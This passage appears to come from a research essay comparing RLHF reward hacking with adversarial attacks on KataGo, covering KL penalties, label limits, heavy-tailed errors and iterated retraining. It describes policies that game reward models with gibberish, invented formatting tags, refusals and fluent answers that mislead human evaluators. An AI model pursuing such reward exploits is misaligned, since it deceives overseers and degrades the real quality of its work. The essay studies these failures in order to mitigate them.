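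Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n only selects among responses, so all of its divergence comes from favouring higher scores. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights, and a change that raises the score can also alter features that have no effect on it. Suppose a policy begins one response in 20 with "Certainly", and training happens to make it do so every time. This change alone produces a divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, even if the word doesn't affect the score. Choosing the best of 20 responses produces at most about 2 nats, and if ties are rare, the chosen response outscores a new response from the original policy about 95% of the time, close to the limit of n/(n + 1) that Beirami and colleagues derive.

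Divergence also accumulates differently in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the previous step's policy, and Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, whereas doubling the number of samples in best-of-n adds at most 0.69 nats.

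KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimized against a reward model. A policy can move 10 nats without raising its score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly with a much smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look more alike when matched by proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method.

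### The limit set by labels

An attacker in Go can use extra computation to play more games and learn more about what wins, because the rules determine the winner of each game. In RLHF, extra computation produces only more scores from the same reward model, so new evidence about quality has to come from new comparisons, made by people or by a substitute for them. Liu and colleagues fitted their judges to about 164,000 labelled examples, and the policy received roughly 60 scores for every label.

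Training a reward model repeatedly on the same labels does not help much. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. On a measure of prediction error where guessing gives 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra passes had no effect on the gold score. More labels led to better gold scores and less overoptimization, but the researchers could not find as neat a formula for this effect as they had for the effect of reward model size.

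Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a formula for a simplified world. It contains a fixed collection of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. People, or a gold model, compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come later. The starting policy picks a relevant response without any knowledge of the rewards. A trained policy may use the comparisons, but its average divergence from the starting policy must stay within K nats. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

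σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The proof treats them separately.

The untrained policy chooses blindly, so the reward of its choice varies around the average with standard deviation σ. The KL budget keeps the trained policy within K nats of the untrained one, and a standard inequality from information theory then limits its gain in reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

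M labelled comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The formula includes an extra 1 because the policy can choose an average response when none of the compared ones is better.

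With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, 2pM is 6,000 and the label term is about 8.7 nats. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 8.7 nats at around 16,000 responses per prompt. Further optimization can still raise the proxy score, but in this model it cannot raise the limit on the gold reward. More labels do raise that limit, but very slowly.

| Comparisons (M), with p = 0.01 | Label term (nats) | Largest possible gain |
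|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17σ |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 4.33σ |
| 3 million | 11.0 | 4.69σ |

Doubling the number of labels raises the largest possible gain by about 4%, and multiplying it by ten raises the gain by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller budget would waste information in the labels and a larger one would risk overoptimization.

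The formula gives a ceiling, and a real procedure may fall well short of it. To show that the ceiling has roughly the right shape, the researchers built a method that ranks a small set of responses by comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can hold 774 responses, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt when p is 0.01. The best of eight is on average about 1.4σ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 4.17σ. The method's guarantee comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling only when both the KL budget and the number of useful comparisons are very large.

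The researchers then tested the predicted effect of labels on real language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also tried an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This method makes high-scoring responses more probable without discarding the others.

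Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the curve a + b√(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A straight line in M explained at most about 57%, so the returns on extra labels clearly diminish. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a + b ln M has almost the same shape over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, a + b ln M fitted about equally well, and with noisy labels it fitted very slightly better. The square root had a statistically significant advantage with the larger proxies and noise-free labels.

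The assumptions matter more than the closeness of the fit. The gold scores were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts the researchers examined, and all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because in the simplified world learning that one response is good gives no information about any other, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalizes. The test prompts were all new, so the proxies had not been trained on comparisons between answers to them. If p is taken literally, it would have been close to zero and the labels almost useless, yet the proxies clearly improved with more labels. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. No one can measure it directly from a dataset, so 8.7 nats is an illustration of the formula and not a safe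 budget for a real system.

The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The lack of a trained policy limits the advice about KL budgets, because part of a trained policy's KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward. A budget that suits best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning long before it had used the information in the labels, and a larger budget would not show when that information had been used up.

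## A pretrained starting point instead of a random one

The Go attacker began with random weights and could play any legal move, however strange. A language model already writes fluently when RLHF starts, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from that starting point. The fluent start and the penalty make training very unlikely to produce gibberish. They do much less to prevent exploits written in ordinary prose, which can be harder for people to notice.

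### What each learner starts with

Wang and colleagues' attacker started from random weights, so it needed weak opponents at first. It could still learn from games it lost, because its network was trained to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. The training did not reward moves for resembling normal play, so the attacker could end up with a style that loses to amateurs.

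A pretrained language model can earn reward from the first training step because it already writes passable answers. It also already writes refusals, praise and confident explanations, and training can turn these into exploits of the reward model.

Pretraining also limits which exploits a policy is likely to learn. Training can reinforce only the responses that the policy produces, and early in training those depend on the pretrained model. If developers use a KL penalty, it also reduces the reward for responses that the policy makes more likely than the pretrained model did.

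### The price of an improbable response

For a single prompt, the penalized objective of RLHF is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives response y, and both sums run over all possible responses. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

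J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. π* reweights the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose that the reference model gives an ordinary answer a probability of 0.1, and the answer scores 2. An exploit has a probability of one in a billion and scores 12. Under the best policy, the exploit's probability divided by the ordinary answer's is

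10⁻⁸ · exp(10/β).

The exploit is only about 0.0002 times as likely as the ordinary answer at β = 1, but more than two billion times as likely at β = 0.25. The two are equally likely when 10/β equals the natural logarithm of 10⁸, which gives a β of about 0.54. If we count only these two responses, the exploit's share rises from 15% at β = 0.6 to 83% at β = 0.5. A developer who lowers β slightly in the hope of further improvement could therefore end up with a policy that mostly exploits the reward model.

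The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The starting policy would have about a 1% chance of writing this exploit even once in ten million attempts, roughly the number in Liu and colleagues' longest runs. Training would probably miss it even at β = 0.25, unless reinforcing more probable responses first made the exploit more likely.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

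In April 2026, Zhang, Huo and colleagues tested what a search can find when it isn't steered towards fluent text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, they trained an attacking model against a frozen reward model, using only its scores and no KL penalty, and set up the search so that the scored text lay outside ordinary language. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They compared the attacker's output with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts, using eight attempts per prompt.

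| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker's text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Attacker's text after training | +43.78 | 100% |

People can recognize the attacker's text as gibberish, yet all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answers. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model does not give high scores to nonsense in general. Training found particular patterns that the reward model scores too highly, much as the adversarial blocker's training found positions that made the runner fall. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen3, the same attack averaged +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5.

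This experiment is the closest counterpart to the Go attack in that the attacker could use any input the reward model accepts, however absurd it looks to a person. It also shows that a reward model's high rank on a benchmark of ordinary responses is little evidence of how well it scores very unusual ones. But it does not show that gibberish is the best exploit, since the researchers did not search for fluent exploits of the same reward models.

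An ordinary language model would almost never write such text, and a KL penalty makes it expensive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the price for another reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the reference model's own text. The reference model, a Llama 2 chat model, gave this sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would have a divergence of

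0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats.

Its average score would rise by 1% of the difference between the two scores, or about 0.02. A developer could instead choose the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses for roughly the same divergence.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues' gibberish outscores GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points, a much larger lead. If it were as improbable as the Starling sequence, a policy that always wrote it would still lose more to the penalty than it gained whenever β was above about 0.02. The actual penalty may well be higher, because their texts could be much longer, but they did not measure it.

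### KL penalties in practice

A penalty that rules out gibberish may still allow other exploits. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given divergence from that point, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without, but no higher gold score. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

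Choosing β is therefore as hard as choosing when to stop, because the proxy score does not show where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. They also report that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but did not know why.

Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training a Llama policy against their largest non-reasoning judge. The policy exploited the judge in much the same way at every weight. They saw no benefit from the penalty and left it out by default, so the policy that learned to refuse requests had trained without one. They did not test the penalty with reasoning judges, and whether it would have prevented the refusals is unknown.

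These weights are not directly comparable with the β in the formula because they were used with GRPO, which divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores within the group. When the eight responses in a group have nearly equal scores, this magnifies the small differences between them relative to the fixed penalty, so a weight of 0.1 can be a weaker restraint than it appears.

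In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a case where the penalty helped greatly. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, with rewards from either a 1.5-billion-parameter judge or a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. The table shows the share of test problems the policies answered correctly.

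| Training | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge saw the correct answer to every problem, yet policies without regularization learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without a KL penalty but rose by 18 points with one. For the smaller policy, the benefit was within the variation between runs. When the reward came from the rule instead of the judge, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points. Staying near the starting point helps a policy less when its reward is mostly reliable.

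This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. In a run without regularization, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping earlier might have brought some of the same benefit. But early stopping cannot easily explain Ackermann and colleagues' result on general instructions. They chose a stopping point for every run in that test, and the KL penalty still raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference answers from 21.7% to 27.6%. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the gain reflects closer agreement with that model. The researchers also searched for the best penalty weight in each setting, which may be why they found a benefit that others missed.

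*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty is thus an unreliable substitute for a reward model that doesn't overrate what the policy writes.

Gradient regularization, the best method in the table, subtracts from the training objective a multiple of the squared size of the reward's gradient, which measures how sharply the average reward changes when the policy's weights change. Training then favours policies whose reward would stay high if their weights changed slightly, but it does not hold the policy near its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that slightly changing a response that exploits the reward model would often lose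 the high score, whereas the quality of real answers changes more gradually.

The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularization could favour an exploit that sits on a broad plateau. The invented platform rules may be one, since they earned high scores from several judges across many requests. Nobody has tested the method on them.

### How a tiny divergence can buy a huge score

Kwa and colleagues also describe how a KL penalty can fail completely, however large β is, when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows.

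Suppose that, for the reference model, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. Now suppose that a policy raises this chance to one in a thousand and leaves everything else in proportion. Its average score rises by at least about 1, because 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The responses in question have become a million times more probable, but they still make up only a thousandth of the output, so the divergence is roughly

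0.001 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.014 nats.

The policy can do even better with more extreme scores. The reference model has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of scoring above a million. Raising this chance to one in ten thousand adds at least 100 to the average score and about 0.003 nats to the divergence. In the limit, the policy can achieve an arbitrarily large gain with arbitrarily little divergence.

If the extreme scores come from the reward model's errors, this policy is no better than the reference model. At least 99.9% of its responses come from the reference model's distribution, and the rest score highly because of those errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". In the earlier formula, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

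With a light tail, the KL divergence needed to make a high score more likely grows roughly in proportion to the score. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to one in a thousand would again add about 1 to the average. But this would take about 1 nat, some 70 times as much as with the heavy tail, because such scores would start out so improbable.

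The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 samples of a Llama model's text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A high-scoring piece of gibberish does not by itself make the tail heavy, because the tail also depends on how likely the reference model is to write it.

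A penalty can be unsafe even if the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as β shrinks if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. In their example without independence, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 to the scores of responses with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all other responses perfectly.

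The errors in this example average zero at every level of quality. Yet only about one response in a billion scores above 6 because of real quality, while about one in a thousand is a mediocre response that scores above 6 because of a large error. Selecting for very high scores therefore selects almost only mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Such a dependence also explains Liu and colleagues' results better than heavy tails do, because their judges could not give a score above 9.

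### Stricter penalties

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL divergence with a measure that charges more for making rare responses common. One such measure, the chi-squared divergence, averages the ratio of the new probability to the old one instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] − 1,

where E is the average over the trained policy's responses. In the first heavy-tailed example, a thousandth of the output had become a million times more probable. The KL divergence was about 0.01 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

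Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this measure is useful. They assume only that the proxy score and true quality are correlated on the reference model's behaviour. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages there, and call them p and q. If their correlation is ρ, then

p = ρq + √(1 − ρ²) · u,

where u is the part of the score uncorrelated with quality, with mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of u by more than √χ². Rearranging gives a guaranteed minimum for the real improvement:

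gain in q ≥ ( gain in p − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ) / ρ.

With a correlation ρ of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a policy whose score has risen by 2 standard deviations must have improved in quality by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. With a divergence of 1,000, the subtracted term grows from 1.2 to about 19, so the score would have to rise by more than about 19 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching penalty weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A less reliable proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty, but developers can only estimate ρ because they cannot observe true quality.

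Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Chi-squared penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of weight. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from drifting towards responses that the preference data barely covers. They prove a stronger guarantee for a method with a chi-squared term. Their method trains directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, so their work supports the theory more than it tests training against a reward model.

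The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case, at order 1. At order 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), or about 6.9 nats in the heavy-tailed example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed budget of Rényi divergence above order 1 limits how far the proxy score can rise. With order 2, the best policy is proportional to

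π₀(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0),

where the budget determines the threshold t. The weight of a response now grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, not exponentially. With the threshold at 0, the exploit that scored 12 in the earlier example gets only six times the boost of the ordinary answer that scored 2. Its prior is 100 million times smaller, so it stays negligible.

To test the idea, Zhang, Li and colleagues made a proxy reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the policy's scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. The researchers used the same penalty weight throughout. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so that weight restrains a policy at least as strongly at higher orders,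 and some of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty.

They also repeated the gibberish attack with penalties. Under a KL penalty, the target's scores kept rising while an independent reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, both rose and levelled off. But the attacker's output was already garbled before training, and the penalty only discouraged the attacker from moving away from that starting point, so the experiment does not test whether a KL penalty keeps an ordinary, fluent policy from writing gibberish.

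Another option is to limit the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method whose reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. If GPT-5's average answer were the reference, an answer with the same score would earn 0.5 and the average gibberish almost exactly 1. The advantage of gibberish would shrink from 26.3 points to 0.5, and even a weak KL penalty would outweigh it.

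A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it does not correct errors in how the reward model ranks outputs. Liu and colleagues' bounded scores show that exploitation can continue without extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues add that limiting the reward can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

### Fluent exploits and human readers

A fluent exploit can win under a penalty even if gibberish scores much higher. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example was gibberish, and add a fluent exploit that scores 6 and that the reference model writes once in a thousand responses. The table gives each response's share under the best policy, counting only these three.

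| β | Ordinary answer (scores 2) | Fluent exploit (scores 6) | Gibberish (scores 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 24.7% | 74.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 83.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.25 | almost 0% | 0.004% | over 99.99% |

The fluent exploit is the most common response for any β between about 0.43 and 0.87, although its reward is half that of the gibberish. Real gibberish usually has a probability far below one in a billion, which would widen this range. Even without a penalty, the prior makes fluent exploits more likely, because they are close to what the policy writes when training begins.

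In Go, a person can often see that the attacker is playing badly, and gibberish from a language model is just as easy to spot. A fluent exploit may be harder to spot, because a response close to the prior looks like the text people expect from a chatbot. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF than before.

A fluent exploit can still be easy to spot, as Liu and colleagues' refusals were. A penalty can also block an obvious exploit without leaving a subtler one in its place, as the rise in mathematics accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5% shows. Starting from a pretrained model therefore mainly changes the kind of exploit that appears. Gibberish becomes much less likely, and the remaining exploits are more likely to be readable text, some of which will persuade human readers as well as earn a high reward.

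## A reward model can be retrained and is thrown away

Developers can retrain a reward model between rounds of RLHF and discard it at the end, so its weaknesses do less harm than KataGo's, which matter for as long as people play against it. In experiments, retraining usually removes the exploit that the policy has just found, and repeated retraining reduces overoptimization. But new exploits often follow, and a policy that has learned one may not recover. Retraining also cannot remove an exploit that fools the people who supply the labels.

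### Where a reward model has to be right

If e(x, y) is the reward model's error on a response, the average error in a policy's reward for a prompt is

Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. An error therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy writes the response. Suppose a reward model overrates some gibberish by 26 points, but the policy writes it once in a billion responses. This adds 0.000000026 points to the average. If the model also overrates a confident tone by half a point, and one response in ten has that tone, the second error adds 0.05 points, about two million times as much.

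KataGo must handle any position an opponent can steer it into, but a reward model used only for RLHF scores just the policy's own responses. It needs to score accurately what the policy writes now and what the policy can learn to write before the reward model is next retrained. Shorter rounds make this easier, because the policy has less time to move away from the responses that people compared.

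Some developers keep using their reward models after training. Bukharin and colleagues list moderation of a released system's output among the uses of reward models. A reward model used this way must handle anything users can get the system to write, so its position is closer to KataGo's.

### The exchange between Greenblatt and Gleave

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave debated how much these differences matter, in public comments on the posts that had compared reward models with KataGo. Greenblatt's argument has four steps:

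1. The policy finds a weakness in the reward model and exploits it.
2. Developers keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses, so the exploit turns up among the responses that people label.
3. People see that it is bad, and their labels lower its score in the next reward model.
4. The policy stops earning reward for the exploit. If it finds another, the same thing happens again.

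On this view, developers with a fragile reward model need more labels, but they don't end up with a bad policy. Greenblatt described robustness as a matter of sample efficiency, meaning how much improvement each label produces. In his account, the reward model only had to be mostly right about the current policy's responses, and each batch of labels would make a little more optimization safe. He did not claim that the process would end with a reward model able to withstand any attack.

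Gleave largely accepted this for plain iterated RLHF, in which developers repeat the cycle of labelling, refitting and training. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, and that this outcome would probably not be dangerous. But he had three objections.

The number of labels needed might grow exponentially with the number of quirks in the reward model. Suppose it has ten quirks, such as overrating long or flattering responses, and a response can exploit any combination of them. Ten batches of labels are enough if each batch corrects one quirk everywhere, but if each corrects only one combination, there are 1,023 combinations to correct. Gleave expected the problem to be worst when developers want a model to learn something its pretraining did not teach, because that takes much more reinforcement learning and the policy might exploit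 the reward model faster than people could label its responses.

Greenblatt replied that developers already collected labels during training, that RLHF was commercially popular, and that its sample efficiency seemed to improve with larger models. He also doubted that RLHF would need to teach models new abilities for them to reach superhuman performance. Predicting human writing well enough may already require a model to be more capable than the writers, in which case RLHF would only need to bring out that ability. Gleave countered that RLHF might look better than it is because people mostly see the tasks it works on.

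Another objection was that people cannot correct what they cannot judge. Greenblatt had conceded from the start that the labellers must not be fooled, but he treated this as a separate problem from the reward model's robustness. Gleave saw a possible solution in letting labellers answer "I don't know" and training the reward model to do the same for unfamiliar responses, but he expected this to be hard.

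The last objection was that behaviour might persist once training has rewarded it. A mistake by the reward model strengthens whatever part of the policy produces the exploit. When labels later expose the exploit, training might remove that part or might make it harder to detect. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect the behaviour to persist. He thought exploits of a reward model would be mostly harmless and would appear early enough for companies to have a commercial reason to fix them. Gleave called persistence his central concern in the first discussion, but in a later one he said his view did not depend on it.

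### KataGo after training on the attack

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Wang and colleagues report that the existing cyclic-adversary's win rate then fell steadily. Against a network released in May 2023, it won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move. That result is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 7%, but the same attacker had won 97.3% of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

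This result favours Greenblatt, because fewer than one training game in a thousand was enough to stop a known exploit. But the researchers then resumed training the attacker against the new networks. After another 1,154.9 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a circular group, but in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it was trained on but not close variations of them, and this pattern is behind Gleave's worry about the number of labels.

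Wang and colleagues noted that each point of win rate took more computation than it had against the original KataGo. They thought much more adversarial training might make the program too computationally demanding to exploit. KataGo's developer continued this training and raised the share of adversarial games to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested the later networks.

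| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger group | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger group | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker leads KataGo into giving away two stones. KataGo predicts that it can then recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the forbidden moves. Deeper search weakened the gift attack more than it weakened the cyclic attacks.

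In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks that had beaten the December network. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only about 290 more GPU-days of training. The win rates in the table show that 17 months of patching had not fixed the original weakness. They do not measure how robustness changed over time, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and on different schedules.

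### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the same paper, the researchers also ran the contest deliberately, for nine rounds. In each round, a KataGo network played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself. When its win rate levelled off, the researchers froze the network and trained the attacker against it.

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on. At 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of games against the previous attacker, and the final network also beat the earlier attackers. But the ninth and last attacker won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained a fresh attacker that had not played the intermediate networks. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the final network.

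The defence did have some effect. The fresh attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had almost always beaten the unprotected KataGo at that level. But the defence also weakened the final network, which lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

All nine attackers used circular groups, varying their size, their location and the stones inside them. A human amateur can defend against every version by capturing the small group inside the loop in time. The network did not learn this general defense from nine rounds of examples. Gleave doubted that ordinary RLHF, which trains against exploits only as they arise, would make a reward model robust when deliberate adversarial training had not done so for other systems. The result supports that doubt, but it doesn't show whether the number of examples needed grows exponentially.

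The results are weaker evidence about the policy that RLHF produces. The attackers trained for long periods between updates to the victim, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Developers can update a reward model after a much shorter training run. The paper suggests, but does not test, updating a victim while an attacker is still learning, which would be closer to what Greenblatt described.

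The standard for success is also harsher in Go. The final network failed because a new attacker could beat it, whereas nobody trains a new policy against the last reward model once RLHF is over. When a defence blocks one exploit in Go, the attacker's easiest option is probably to find another, since beating KataGo without one would take superhuman play. A language model that loses an exploit can often raise its score by giving a better answer instead.

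### What repeated RLHF should gain

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), to predict the effect of replacing the reward model during training. As before, R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose that developers divide the distance d into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each. Every round covers d/k and adds

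(d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so k rounds gain β · d · ln k over a single round of the same total distance. With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, the gold reward changes as follows.

| Rounds (k) | Predicted gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 6.2 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.7. Going from one round to two takes one extra batch of labels, while going from four to eight takes four for the same gain.

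The prediction looks better for Greenblatt if developers keep the length of each round fixed and let the total distance grow. With rounds of length 2.5, each round adds about 1.35 to quality, so the total gain is proportional to the number of rounds. This matches his claim that each batch of labels makes a little more optimization safe.

Both versions assume that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The first assumption, which is close to the point in dispute, means that every new reward model is as reliable about the latest policy as the first was about the original one, and that the latest policy has as much room to improve as the original had. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. They also warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because their curve breaks down at very short distances. Even where the formula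 holds, new rounds reduce only the overoptimization that β describes. They do not change α or the associated share of each score gain, which comes from random noise in the reward model.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

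In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each time from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, partly because they had four times as much data by the end. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did far better than the first one, with the same amount of data, so their improvement came from labels on more relevant responses. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's second and third steps.

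The gains shrank with each round and had mostly levelled off after three, though a little overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also drifted apart again at high divergence, which the average scores did not fully show. Gao and colleagues' formula instead predicts a steady gain from each additional round of fixed length, but it assumes that distance builds up across rounds, which does not happen when policies restart each time.

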